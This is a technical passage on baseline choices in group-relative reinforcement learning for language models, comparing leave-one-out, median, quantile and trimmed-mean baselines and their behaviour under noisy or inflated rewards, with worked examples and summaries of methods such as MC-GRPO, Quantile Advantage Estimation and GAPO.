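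When rewards are skewed, the median is a biased estimate of the mean. For an exponential distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the median is 0.69, and sampling more rollouts does not remove the difference. Huber-type estimates are also biased, but less so. Li and colleagues acknowledge this for the centre used in their dual-channel method. It equals the mean for symmetric distributions, but for skewed ones they call it a robust reference, not an estimate of the mean. In a trimmed mean, k sets the trade-off between robustness and bias, with no trimming bias at k = 0 and the same bias as the median at the largest k.

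Rewards are usually skewed on hard prompts, where most rollouts score near zero and a few score high. At a solve rate of 40%, the expected pass/fail reward is 0.4, but the median of a large group is almost always 0. In Example B, with one pass among eight rollouts, the mean is 0.125, while the median and every trimmed mean that cuts at least one reward from each end are 0. These estimators discard the single pass whether it is a false positive or the only correct answer in the group.

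## What a change of baseline can and cannot do to the expected update

If each rollout's baseline leaves out that rollout's own reward, the choice between a mean, a median and a Huber centre does not change the average update, only how widely individual updates scatter around it. Robust baselines are attractive because one wrong reward can distort a whole group, as in Example A, but much of that distortion cancels when training averages over thousands of groups.

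### Leave-one-out baselines

Write s_i for the score ∇log π(y_i|x) of rollout i, and let its baseline b_i be any function of the other G − 1 rollouts and their rewards. With the other rollouts held fixed, b_i is a constant, so it cancels as any constant baseline does:

E[b_i s_i | the others] = b_i ∇ Σ π(y|x) = 0.

This holds whatever the other rollouts are, so it also holds on average over them, and therefore

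E[(r_i − b_i) s_i] = E[r_i s_i].

*Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the proof in this general form. The proof holds however b_i combines the other rewards, so it covers a mean, a median, a trimmed mean and a Huber centre. Li and colleagues define a leave-one-out version of their robust centre for the same reason, but they train with a centre that includes the rollout's own reward.

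In this result, r_i is the recorded reward. If r_i equals the true reward plus an error d_i, the average update is ∇J + E[d_i s_i], and neither term contains the baseline. The error term is zero when the error has the same average for every answer, because a constant shift in reward cancels just as a baseline does. If the average error differs between answers, training raises the expected error along with the expected true reward.

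Suppose a policy gives the correct program 10% of the time, a particular wrong program 20% and other wrong programs 70%, and a leaky test suite accepts that particular wrong program. If each kind of answer has its own logit, the average update to a logit is the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the expected reward.

| Answer | Probability | Average update, correct rewards | Average update, leaky test suite |
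|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 10% | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| Wrong program that passes | 20% | −0.02 | +0.14 |
| Other wrong programs | 70% | −0.07 | −0.21 |

Training pushes the wrong program up twice as hard as the correct one, and every leave-one-out baseline gives the same last column.

The result also means that, without a divisor, the reversed signs in Example A are noise rather than bias. The recorded 8.0 makes the update in its own group bad, but the same error in another group pushes down other answers from the same policy, and over many groups these pushes cancel. The mis-scored rollout's own advantage does not cancel. It is 7.6 under both the leave-one-out mean and the leave-one-out median, because the mean and median of the other seven rewards are both 0.4.

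### How much noise a robust baseline removes

The toy policy, which picks the right or the wrong answer with equal probability, shows how much a robust baseline can help. Suppose the scorer adds 10 to a random 5% of the rewards in groups of eight. The average update stays at 0.25 because the error does not depend on the answer, but the variance of the group's gradient estimate rises sharply.

| Baseline | Variance, all rewards correct | Variance, 5% of rewards 10 too high |
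|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out mean | 0.0022 | 0.172 |
| Leave-one-out median | 0.025 | 0.178 |
| Best fixed number | 0 | 0.148 |

The reward errors multiply the variance under the mean baseline by 77, and even the best baseline would remove only 14% of that variance. No baseline computed from the other rollouts can do better than the best fixed number, because its own fluctuations add variance. Most of the noise comes from the inflated reward itself, which enters its own rollout's advantage in full under any baseline.

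In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, Han and Hu (2026) derive the general result that estimating the expected reward from a group of size G, instead of knowing it exactly, adds variance of order 1/G², while the rest of the variance is of order 1/G. A better estimate of the expected reward can therefore remove a smaller share of the variance as groups grow.

The median does slightly worse than the mean here even with errors present, and eleven times worse without them, partly because the toy example has a single parameter, so all scores lie along one line. If the scores of different rollouts were at right angles, which is probably closer to what happens in a large model, the median's variance would be about 4% lower than the mean's with errors and about 75% higher without them. In both cases, the median removes little of the noise that the errors cause.

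Clipping the recorded rewards to the range from 0 to 1 works far better because it changes the mis-scored rollout's own reward, which a baseline cannot do. In the toy example, clipping lowers the variance under the leave-one-out mean to 0.0029. It also introduces some bias, because a wrong answer with an inflated reward now counts as a pass, and the average update falls by 5%.

The baseline that makes the update least noisy need not be close to the expected reward. Han and Hu give it as E[r‖s‖²]/E[‖s‖²], which weights each reward by the squared length of its score s. For a policy with one logit and success rate p, this is 1 − p. At p = 0.1, the expected reward is 0.1 but the best baseline is 0.9, and with that baseline right and wrong answers both contribute 0.09 to the update. In language models, longer answers have longer scores and length tends to correlate with reward, so Han and Hu warn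 that the mean reward may be far from the best baseline. An accurate robust estimate of the mean would have the same weakness.

### When the result fails

The proof requires the policy to sample rollouts independently, but the scoring errors can be correlated. Sakib (2026) proves this in *Luck Is Not Skill* for groups whose rollouts share the same random tool failures or grader faults. Once that shared noise is fixed, each rollout's score function still averages to zero, so correlated verifier errors within a group do not break the invariance.

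The invariance fails if someone alters the other rewards after seeing answer i. In the toy example, an adversary could set every other reward to 1 when answer i is right and to 0 when it is wrong. The baseline would then always equal the rollout's own reward, and the rollout would contribute nothing to the update. If rewards are unbounded and the baseline is a mean, the adversary can reverse the average update by changing one other reward. A leave-one-out median would move by at most one place in the sorted list, so a robust baseline does protect the average update here. The breakdown point is defined against this kind of adversary. A milder case arises when a model judge grades all the rollouts in one prompt, because a persuasive wrong answer can lower the scores of the other answers.

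Sakib points out that a divisor including the rollout's own reward also breaks the invariance, because the number multiplying the score then depends on the answer.

The last condition concerns the clipping of probability ratios, not rewards. The policy that generates the rollouts often differs slightly from the policy being trained, because updates have happened since or because the two run on different software. Importance sampling corrects for this by multiplying each rollout's contribution by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies. The weighted scores still average zero, so the baseline still cancels. But many systems clip the ratio to keep it from becoming extreme, and Han and Hu show that the weighted scores then generally no longer average zero.

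For example, suppose the generating policy is right half the time and the current one 60% of the time. The ratios are 1.2 for a right answer and 0.8 for a wrong one, and the average update is 0.24 with any baseline. If the system clips the ratios to 1.1 and 0.9, the average update becomes 0.22 + 0.05b, where b is the baseline, so replacing a mean with a median now changes the average update. GRPO's clipping also depends on the sign of the advantage, so a baseline that reverses a sign can change which limit applies. The first update after sampling avoids the problem if the sampling and training software compute the same probabilities, because every ratio is then 1.

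### Baselines that include the rollout's own reward

Many implementations compute one baseline per group and subtract it from every reward, including those that went into it. This does change the average update, by an amount that is easy to work out. Let b be any statistic that treats the G rewards alike. The score of the whole group is the sum of the individual scores, so E[b Σ s_i] = ∇E[b], and each rollout accounts for an equal share. The average update per rollout is therefore

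E[(r_i − b) s_i] = ∇( J − E[b]/G ).

Training thus maximises the expected reward minus a fraction 1/G of the expected baseline. When b is the group mean, E[b] equals J, which gives the factor of (G − 1)/G that separates Dr. GRPO from RLOO. *Le Critique* (2026) calls this bias "luckily not too problematic". *Dr. Kernel* found that a leave-one-out baseline produced more programs that were correct and faster than the reference at every turn than GRPO, which stopped improving after about 200 steps. With the 16 rollouts per question used in those experiments, the factor is 0.94, which can explain the gap only if later groups had become much smaller.

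A median baseline does more than rescale the expected update. Suppose a policy with one logit and success rate p generates a group of three rollouts with pass/fail rewards. The score is 1 − p for a right answer and −p for a wrong one. The median is the reward that at least two rollouts received, so a rollout has a nonzero advantage only if both of the others received the opposite reward.

- A right answer with two wrong ones has probability p(1 − p)² and advantage 1, so it adds p(1 − p)² · (1 − p) to the average.
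- A wrong answer with two right ones has probability (1 − p)p² and advantage −1, so it adds (1 − p)p² · p.

The average update per rollout is the sum,

p(1 − p) [ (1 − p)² + p² ],

whereas a leave-one-out baseline gives p(1 − p). At p = 0.5 the median's update is 0.125 instead of 0.25, a reduction of half. At p = 0.1 it is 0.0738 instead of 0.09, a reduction of only 18%. Compared with a leave-one-out baseline, the median thus gives the hard prompt 64% more weight relative to the even one. An easy prompt with p = 0.9 gains just as much, because the expression in brackets is the same for p and 1 − p.

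The bracket is a weight on the gradient of p, the same for any policy, not only one with a single logit. The table gives this weight for groups of three and eight.

| Success rate | Leave-one-out | Group mean, G = 3 | Group median, G = 3 | Group mean, G = 8 | Group median, G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.99 |

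The weight is always positive, so the median still pushes each prompt's success rate upwards and changes only how much each prompt counts. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) describes such effects by the function h(p) that training maximises in place of p. Plain REINFORCE has h(p) = p, and GRPO has approximately h(p) = arcsin(√p). The median of three has h(p) = p − p² + 2p³/3. Its effect on the relative weight of a prompt with p = 0.1 and one with p = 0.5 is nearly the same as that of GRPO's divisor. The harder prompt gets 1.64 times the weight of the other under the median of three and about 1.67 times under GRPO. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) similarly finds that rules giving hard examples extra weight amount to adding a term to the training objective.

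*MC-GRPO* (2026) subtracts a median shared by the whole group and reports its largest accuracy gains at the smallest rollout budgets. It attributes these gains to a steadier baseline and fewer reversed signs. But a shared median also reweights prompts most in small groups, which could explain the gains too, and a comparison with the group mean cannot separate the two explanations. A leave-one-out median would help separate them because it does not reweight prompts.

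### The difficulty bias of group advantages

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use "bias" in a different sense in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*. They compare the advantage r − mean with r − p, where p is the true success rate. They average the difference only over mixed groups, which contain at least one pass and one failure, because other groups contribute no update. Within mixed groups, the advantage is too low on average when p is below one half and too high when p is above it. They state that the average error over all groups is zero.

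With a success rate of p = 0.1 and groups of G = 8, the group mean averages 0.176 in mixed groups, which contain both correct and wrong answers. In these groups, a correct answer has an average advantage of 0.79, compared with 0.90 if the baseline were the true success rate. Nearly all of this shortfall comes from including the rollout's own reward in the mean, which scales the expected advantage by 7/8. A leave-one-out mean would remove that factor. A wrong answer in a mixed group has an average advantage of −0.17 instead of −0.10. This extra penalty offsets the zero advantages in the 43% of groups where every answer is wrong. Over all groups, wrong answers average −0.0875, which is 7/8 of −0.10.

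Correcting the advantages only in mixed groups therefore changes the average update and gives some prompts more weight than others. This may be worth doing, but it does not remove a bias from the policy gradient.

Yang and colleagues propose History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW), a correction that keeps a running estimate C of the policy's overall success rate. It compares each group's pass rate with C and multiplies every advantage by λ·exp(±|pass rate − C|), where λ is a constant. When the pass rate is below C, the plus sign applies to correct answers and the minus sign to wrong ones. When it is above C, the signs are reversed. In Example B, with C = 0.5 and λ = 1.3, the single correct answer gets a weight of 1.89 and each wrong answer gets 0.89.

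Adding HA-DW to GRPO raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5 to 48.7. The gain was 2.9 points on Qwen3-8B-Base and 1.4 on a 3B Llama model. Yang and colleagues repeated the 4B comparison over five runs and found a significant improvement on each benchmark. Doubling the group size to 16 without HA-DW gave only about 47.0. With HA-DW but with λ, the constant that multiplies all advantages alike, set to 1, the score was 47.4, so more than half of the gain depended on that constant.

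Difficulty bias arises even when every reward is correct, and it fades as groups grow. Contamination changes the recorded rewards, and larger groups do not remove its effect on the average update. A remedy for difficulty bias can make that effect worse. If the one pass in Example B is a false positive, HA-DW raises its GRPO advantage from 2.65 to about 5.0.

Yang and colleagues tested this risk by flipping the rewards of some hard prompts during training. GRPO's average fell 3.0 points to 43.5, while the average with HA-DW fell 4.6 points to 44.1. This shrank HA-DW's lead from 2.2 points to 0.6.

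### Choosing between a new baseline and a better reward

A leave-one-out baseline is a safe way to reduce variance, because it does not change the expected update as long as the conditions above hold. For pass/fail rewards, the leave-one-out mean is usually better than the median. If the reward errors are systematic, correcting them requires changing the recorded rewards or the weight of each rollout. Systematic errors can be detected by regrading a sample of rollouts with a more reliable method and comparing the average error across different kinds of answer, such as correct and incorrect, long and short, or with and without a suspicious format. If the averages differ, the errors bias the expected update, and no leave-one-out baseline will remove that bias.

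## Median, quantile and trimmed baselines

Three published methods replace GRPO's group mean with a more robust centre. MC-GRPO uses the median, Quantile Advantage Estimation uses an adjustable quantile, and GAPO uses the median of the most tightly clustered rewards. Each improves on GRPO in its own experiments, but none of those experiments tests the baseline on deliberately corrupted rewards. All three methods subtract one shared baseline from every reward in the group, so some of their gains may come from weighting prompts differently rather than from robustness.

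### MC-GRPO

A group of two or four rollouts gives a poor estimate of the expected reward, and *MC-GRPO* aims to make training work at that size. For a budget of G rollouts per prompt, the procedure is:

1. Sample G + 1 rollouts and score them. An even budget thus gives an odd-sized group, whose median is the reward of an actual rollout.
2. Subtract the median of the G + 1 rewards from each reward.
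3. Divide by the MAD plus a small constant ε.
4. Drop the median rollout, whose advantage is zero.
5. Update the policy on the other G rollouts with the usual clipped objective.

The dropped rollout needs no gradient computation, so the overhead is mostly generation time. Qwen3-1.7B took 16% longer to train at G = 2 and 7% longer at G = 8.

*MC-GRPO* attributes the weakness of small groups to sign flips, which happen when a noisy baseline falls on the wrong side of a rollout's reward and gives its advantage the wrong sign. To measure them, the paper generates 128 rollouts for each of 250 prompts and uses all 128 to find the reference sign of each rollout's advantage. It then draws 20 random subsets of two, four and eight rollouts per prompt and counts how often the sign differs from the reference. In all three combinations of model and dataset, flips were more frequent in subsets of two and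 four than in subsets of eight, and the median caused fewer than the mean.

The median's lead at two rollouts is puzzling, because the usual median of two values is their mean. The difference must come from an extra rollout or from another definition of the median. For example, PyTorch's median function returns the lower of two values, which would give the worse rollout an advantage of zero rather than a negative advantage.

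True sign reversals also require more than two reward levels, since a group-mean baseline cannot reverse a sign when rewards are pass/fail. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the reward is 2 for an exact match with the reference answer, 1.5 for an equal number in another form and 0 otherwise. If the expected reward is 1.2, training should reinforce an answer worth 1.5. But if the only other rollout earns 2, the group mean is 1.75 and training suppresses the 1.5 answer.

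Another experiment deliberately flips the signs of a random fraction of the advantages in each group while training Qwen3-1.7B at G = 8. Accuracy falls steadily as the fraction grows, and flipping 5% lowers it by about four points. This probably overstates the harm from a noisy baseline, because a random flip can hit the rollout with the largest advantage. A baseline error flips the advantages only of rollouts whose rewards lie between the right baseline and the wrong one. Without a divisor, these flipped advantages are never larger than the baseline error.

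Both experiments concern sampling noise in small groups. Neither adds false rewards, and *MC-GRPO* leaves open whether the median helps with noisier scorers such as learned reward models. The table gives final accuracy in percent, with GRPO first and MC-GRPO second.

| Model and dataset | G = 2 | G = 4 | G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, GSM8K | 78.9 → 83.5 | 81.3 → 84.0 | 84.5 → 84.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 76.6 → 77.9 | 77.3 → 79.7 | 79.0 → 79.0 |
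| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 65.0 → 68.6 | 67.8 → 70.2 | 70.0 → 70.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 78.8 → 81.9 | 80.2 → 82.8 | 80.2 → 82.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 72.2 → 76.8 | 74.4 → 76.6 | 75.8 → 77.0 |

The average gain falls from 3.5 points at G = 2 to 2.4 at G = 4 and 0.9 at G = 8, as one would expect if the median mainly reduces sampling noise. Qwen3-4B is an exception, since it still gains 2.6 points at G = 8. Each figure is a single accuracy with no spread over repeated runs, and MATH-500 has only 500 problems, so its sampling error is about two points. On the competition sets AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, the reported gains of 6.7 and 5 points each represent two more problems solved. But the median also beat the mean in almost every comparison within Dr. GRPO and DAPO, a GRPO variant with looser upper clipping that skips groups whose rewards are all equal. Overall, the median did better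 in 44 of 45 comparisons, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Whether the extra rollout explains the gain

MC-GRPO uses one more rollout per prompt than the GRPO runs in the table. To control for this, *MC-GRPO* includes a version of GRPO that also samples G + 1 rollouts, subtracts their mean, and drops the rollout with the advantage closest to zero. On Qwen3-1.7B, this version reached 79.7%, 80.4% and 83.3% at G = 2, 4 and 8, well below MC-GRPO at G = 2 and 4.

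The comparison with this control is somewhat biased against the mean, because MC-GRPO drops a rollout that has no effect on the update, while the control usually drops one that does. With pass/fail rewards of 0, 0 and 1, GRPO's advantages are −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41. Dropping one of the failures leaves advantages that don't sum to zero. That may be why the control does worse than ordinary GRPO at G = 4 and G = 8 despite its extra rollout.

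It is also unclear how many rollouts MC-GRPO used at the smallest budget. The main results list "3+1" rollouts for the 83.5% at G = 2, but the control experiment lists "2+1" for the same figure. This makes little difference to the conclusion. Even if MC-GRPO used four rollouts, ordinary GRPO with four reached only 81.3%, so extra sampling explains at most about half of the 4.6-point gain.

The control also keeps GRPO's standard deviation, whereas MC-GRPO divides by the MAD, which is always zero in an odd-sized group of pass/fail rewards. The Dr. GRPO runs use no normalisation, according to the paper's appendix, so they presumably omit the MAD, and the median still gained 4.4 points on average at G = 2. The median itself therefore probably helps in very small groups, although the reweighting of prompts may account for part of the gain.

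### Quantile Advantage Estimation

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, a paper at the ICLR 2026 conference, replace the mean with a quantile that the user can set. The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose K between 0 and 1. The default is 0.4.
2. Set the baseline b to the smallest reward in the group such that at least a fraction K of the group's rewards are no higher than it.
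3. Compute A_i = (r_i − b) / (std + ε), with the usual standard deviation.

With K = 0.5, this gives the median, or the lower of the two middle rewards if the group size is even. For pass/fail rewards, the baseline can only be 0 or 1, and the group's pass rate p determines which:

- **Hard prompts (p ≤ 1 − K).** The baseline is 0. Passes have a positive advantage and failures have none.
- **Easy prompts (p > 1 − K).** The baseline is 1. Failures have a negative advantage and passes have none.

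In Example B, with one pass and seven failures, b is 0 for both the default K and the median. The pass gets an advantage of 1/0.331, or 3.02, and the failures get 0, compared with 2.65 and −0.38 under GRPO. The pass is therefore the only rollout that contributes to the update, whether it is a genuine success or a false positive, whereas an outlier filter would have reduced its influence. With pass/fail rewards, a median or quantile baseline switches between 0 and 1 depending on the prompt's difficulty.

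The switch can be more sensitive to one wrong reward than the mean is. In a group of eight with four passes and K = 0.4, the baseline is 0, so the passes get an advantage of 2 each and the failures get 0. If the verifier wrongly passes one of the failures, the pass rate rises above 0.6 and the baseline jumps to 1. The advantage of the four genuine passes then falls from 2 to 0, and that of the three remaining failures falls from 0 to −2.07. Under GRPO, the same error moves the passes from 1 to 0.77 and the failures from −1 to −1.29.

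A quantile baseline removes the effect of some wrong rewards, but mostly not the ones that matter. A false positive on an easy prompt gets zero advantage, and so does a false negative on a hard prompt. But false positives keep their full effect on hard prompts, where a pass is most likely to be false, and so do correct answers that the verifier rejects on easy prompts. If the policy solves a prompt 95% of the time and a strict answer checker rejects 10% of correct answers, about two thirds of the recorded failures are correct, and the update only suppresses recorded failures.

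### The entropy result

Wu and colleagues designed the method to control the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible outputs. A policy whose entropy collapses keeps producing the same kind of answer and stops exploring, while an entropy explosion makes its outputs so random that it learns little from them. In their DAPO runs on Qwen3-8B-Base, entropy surged early, mostly through rollouts with negative advantages, and accuracy later stalled.

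Their proof treats a whole answer as one action and uses a formula for the change in entropy after a small update:

ΔH ≈ −η Cov( log π, π·(r − b) ),

where η is the step size and the covariance is over answers from the policy. Since log π and π rise together, their covariance is positive, so this expression increases with b. A baseline of 0 therefore gives the smallest change in entropy and a baseline of 1 the largest. Wu and colleagues conclude that the quantile prevents explosion on hard prompts and collapse on easy ones.

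The formula assumes that the advantages average zero under the policy, which is true only when b equals the expected reward. With any other fixed baseline, the policy gradient contains a further term that cancels b, so b = 0 and b = 1 give the same average update and, to first order, the same average change in entropy.

The same cancellation applies to the whole training objective. Wu and colleagues show that the quantile replaces GRPO's weight of √(p(1 − p)) on each prompt with √(p/(1 − p)) on the passes of a hard prompt or √((1 − p)/p) on the failures of an easy one. They describe this as amplifying rare successes and remaining failures. But the average score of a passing answer is ∇p/p and that of a failing answer is −∇p/(1 − p). Multiplying out gives

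- GRPO: √(p(1 − p)) · (∇p/p + ∇p/(1 − p)) = ∇p/√(p(1 − p))
- Quantile, hard prompt: √(p/(1 − p)) · ∇p/p = ∇p/√(p(1 − p))
- Quantile, easy prompt: √((1 − p)/p) · ∇p/(1 − p) = ∇p/√(p(1 − p)).

In large groups, the two methods therefore make the same average update until probability-ratio clipping starts. In small groups, the shared baseline reweights prompts somewhat. With a group of eight, K = 0.4 and no divisor, each prompt gets between 0.71 and 1 times the weight it has under a leave-one-out baseline.

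The method changes training in practice. The next table gives the percentage of single attempts that were correct, first with the mean baseline and then with the quantile baseline. Clip-Higher is DAPO's looser upper clipping limit, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov limit updates on the tokens that drive entropy collapse, and GSPO clips whole answers instead of individual tokens.

| Training recipe and model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
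|---|---|---|---|
| Clip-Higher, Qwen3-8B | 39.7 → 48.2 | 32.7 → 34.9 | 92.1 → 93.0 |
| Clip-Cov, Qwen3-8B | 42.4 → 46.0 | 33.0 → 37.4 | 87.4 → 90.2 |
| KL-Cov, Qwen3-8B | 44.9 → 44.7 | 33.3 → 33.4 | 86.0 → 88.0 |
| GSPO, Qwen3-30B | 43.8 → 47.5 | 31.2 → 32.5 | 90.0 → 89.4 |

The gain ranges from slightly below zero to 8.5 points, and it nearly disappears on both AIME sets when KL-Cov already restrains entropy. With the quantile baseline, about 80% of rollouts had zero advantage throughout training, so the other 20% produced all of the updates.

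Clipping plausibly explains the gains, because its limits depend on the sign of the advantage and the quantile baseline removes one sign from every group. An ablation supports this explanation. With a loose upper clipping limit of 0.28, removing only the penalties for failures on hard prompts worked almost as well as the full method. With a tighter limit of 0.20, removing the rewards for passes on easy prompts mattered more.

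Wu and colleagues base their advice for choosing K on the policy's entropy, not on how many rewards are wrong. They recommend 0.4 when entropy is high and 0.6 when it is low. In their tests, K = 0.8 led to high entropy, long answers and an early plateau, while K = 0.2 was stable but explored too little. This advice doesn't help someone who expects 10% of rewards to be wrong. For pass/fail rewards, probably no rule for choosing K would help, since every K leaves false positives on the hardest prompts in place.

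### GAPO

Graded rewards give a robust baseline more to work with. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *GAPO*, train models to edit code and find that many groups have skewed rewards, which they attribute to outliers. Their baseline is the median of the densest part of the group:

1. Sort the G rewards.
2. Set k to τG, rounded up. The default τ of 0.5 selects half the group.
3. Slide a window of k consecutive rewards along the sorted list and keep the shortest window, the one with the smallest difference between its highest and lowest reward.
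4. Let Q be the median of the rewards in that window.
5. Subtract Q from every reward and divide by √( Σ(r_j − Q)² / (G − 1) ).

No rollout leaves the update. The window determines only the baseline, so an outlier still has an advantage of its own.

The method is less stable than an ordinary median when no part of the group is clearly densest. In Example A, with the best reward recorded as 8.0, the sorted rewards are 0.1 to 0.7 and 8.0. The window excludes the 8.0, as intended, but four windows tie at a length of 0.3. In exact arithmetic the algorithm keeps the lowest, which gives Q = 0.25, so the rollouts with rewards of 0.3 and 0.4 have positive advantages although they are below average. This happens even when all eight rewards are correct. On a computer, rounding errors in the subtraction can make the algorithm choose a different window and move Q as high as 0.55.

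The training data were 51,844 real editing tasks from users inside a company. They covered ten programming languages, with Go, Python and Java making up about 81%. The model sees the surrounding code, the cursor position and recent edits, and writes the replacement code. With similarity defined as 1 minus the normalised edit distance to the user's actual edit, the reward is

r = ½ (1 if the edit matches exactly, otherwise 0) + ½ (similarity).

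Zhang and colleagues trained nine models of 3 to 14 billion parameters with eight rollouts per prompt and averaged the results of three trials. GAPO raised the share of exact matches by 0.5 to 4.4 percentage points over GRPO and by 0.6 to 2.3 points over DAPO. The largest gain over GRPO was for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, from 40.1% to 44.4%.

However, their ablation gives little credit to the baseline alone. Keeping GRPO's standard deviation and changing only the baseline to Q had these effects on exact-match accuracy:

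| Qwen2.5-Coder model | GRPO | New baseline only | New baseline and divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 39.7 | 39.4 | 42.7 |
| 7B | 40.1 | 40.2 | 44.4 |
| 14B | 42.6 | 44.4 | 46.3 |

Within DAPO, changing only the baseline lowered accuracy by 1.4 points for the 3B model and 1.0 for the 7B model. Zhang and colleagues say this is because the change shifts the advantages without removing the influence of outliers. Their own divisor, which measures spread around a robust centre, doesn't remove it either. Li and colleagues prove that with such a divisor, one large outlier still erases the contrast among the other rollouts.

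It is also unclear whether wrong rewards cause the skew. Before training, about 30% of prompts had skewed groups, split almost evenly between the two directions. The reward formula produces skew by itself, because an edit that misses scores below 0.5 and an exact match scores 1. On a hard prompt, seven edits might score between 0.30 and 0.45 while one matches exactly. The outlier is then the only edit that does what the user wanted.

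In this group, the shortest window runs from 0.32 to 0.36, so Q is 0.34 and the exact match has an advantage of 2.59. GAPO therefore reinforces this rare success, but it also reinforces four edits that missed. The group mean of 0.44 would reinforce only one of them. The two divisors in the ablation differ by only 10% here, so it is surprising that the choice between them changes accuracy by up to four points. Reporting the spread across the three trials would help show how much of that change is due to chance.

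### Trimmed means

A trimmed mean is less abrupt than a median and doesn't require GAPO's search for a dense interval. The baseline is the average of the group's G rewards after the k highest and k lowest are removed. Subtracting it from all G rewards, including the removed ones, keeps all G rollouts in the update.

In Example A with the 8.0 reward, trimming one reward from each end removes 0.1 and 8.0. The remaining rewards, 0.2 to 0.7, average 0.45, which is also the mean of the correct rewards, so all seven correctly scored rollouts get advantages with the right sign. The two means match exactly only because the inflated reward belonged to the best rollout. If the scorer gives the 8.0 to the worst rollout, trimming removes 0.2 and 8.0, the baseline is 0.55, and the rollout worth 0.5 gets the wrong sign. The ordinary mean would be 1.44 and would give four of the correctly scored rollouts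 the wrong sign.

As with any other baseline, the inflated rollout itself gets a very large advantage, here 7.55 before division, so recorded rewards still need a limit.

A leave-one-out version removes rollout i before trimming the other rewards. In the same group, the rollout with reward 0.5 has a baseline of 0.44, the average of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. Its advantage is 0.06, which is small but has the right sign.

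As of December 2026, no GRPO training study appears to have used a plain symmetric trimmed mean as its baseline, so the case for it rests on the statistics of small samples and on worked examples like these. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (2025) proposes the reverse of trimming. It generates many rollouts and trains only on the subset whose rewards have the greatest variance, which is made up of some of the highest and some of the lowest. If four rollouts were kept from Example A, this rule would select those recorded as 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 8.0. The rule makes good use of compute when rewards are correct, but it is certain to select a rollout with an inflated reward.

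### The rare-success objection

On a hard prompt, most rollouts fail, so a method that discounts outliers might discard the rare success that the policy most needs to learn from. *XRPO* (2025) describes correct answers on such prompts as "rare but critical" and holds that correct solutions with low probability under the policy give the strongest learning signal. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) adjusts the clipping limits so that rare correct answers on hard problems keep more of their gradient.

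The objection does not apply to robust baselines that leave every rollout in the update. The table shows the baseline for groups of eight rollouts with pass/fail rewards. The row for the 0.4-quantile also applies to GAPO's Q with τ = 0.5.

| Passes in the group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Trimmed, one from each end | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1 |
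| Trimmed, two from each end | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4-quantile | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When one of eight responses passes, every robust baseline is 0. Without a divisor, the pass then has an advantage of 1, compared with 0.875 under the group mean, and the seven failures no longer receive a small penalty. Over many groups, the average update hardly changes. Trimming one reward from each end gives a prompt between 0.84 and 1 times its leave-one-out weight, compared with 0.88 times under the group mean.

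If the trimmed rollouts are also removed from the update, a group with a single pass produces no update. In Example B, trimming discards the pass and one failure, leaving six failures with equal rewards. If the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time, 83% of the groups of eight that contain any pass contain exactly one. At a solve rate of 1%, 97% do. Trimming the update would therefore stop almost all learning on the hardest prompts, and on very easy prompts it would discard most of the lone failures in the same way. MC-GRPO avoids this problem because the rollout it drops has zero advantage.

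With partial credit, a low baseline on hard prompts can also reinforce a failed answer that is less bad than the others. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *CoRPO* that even the group mean can do this. Suppose a judge gives failures negative scores, and a group of eight answers gets four scores of −2, three of −1 and one of 2. The mean is −1.125, so each answer scored −1 has an advantage of 0.125. The median is −1.5, which raises that advantage to 0.5. Garg and colleagues instead use the larger of the group mean and a fixed correctness threshold as the baseline. With a threshold of 0, every failure in this group has a negative advantage.

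A model trained this way on coding reportedly did better than GRPO on mathematics, and one trained on mathematics did better than GRPO on coding. A fixed baseline does not change the average update, so the threshold cannot stop the policy from moving towards near misses on average. If 60% of answers score −2, 39% score −1 and 1% score 2, the expected reward is −1.57. A near miss scores above that, so training makes near misses more likely on average with any fixed baseline. Penalising every failure, and the worst ones most, still shifts probability towards the others. To prevent this, the reward has to give less credit to near misses.

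Researchers disagree about whether a lone pass should get a large advantage. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) notes that when successes are rare, GRPO's update is noisy because it estimates their contribution from very few rollouts, often one. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) omits the standard deviation for a similar reason, to avoid emphasising groups whose baseline depends on a single success.

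Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) add in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that a correct final answer can be a lucky guess. On a question with four options, random guessing produces an average of four correct answers in a group of 16. If the policy can work out the answer 5% of the time and guesses otherwise, only 17% of its correct answers come from reasoning. When a group of 16 contains one correct answer, GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.87 whether it was reasoned or guessed. The problem also occurs outside multiple choice, since about half of the problems in their mathematics training set have guessable answers, such as small whole numbers or simple fractions.

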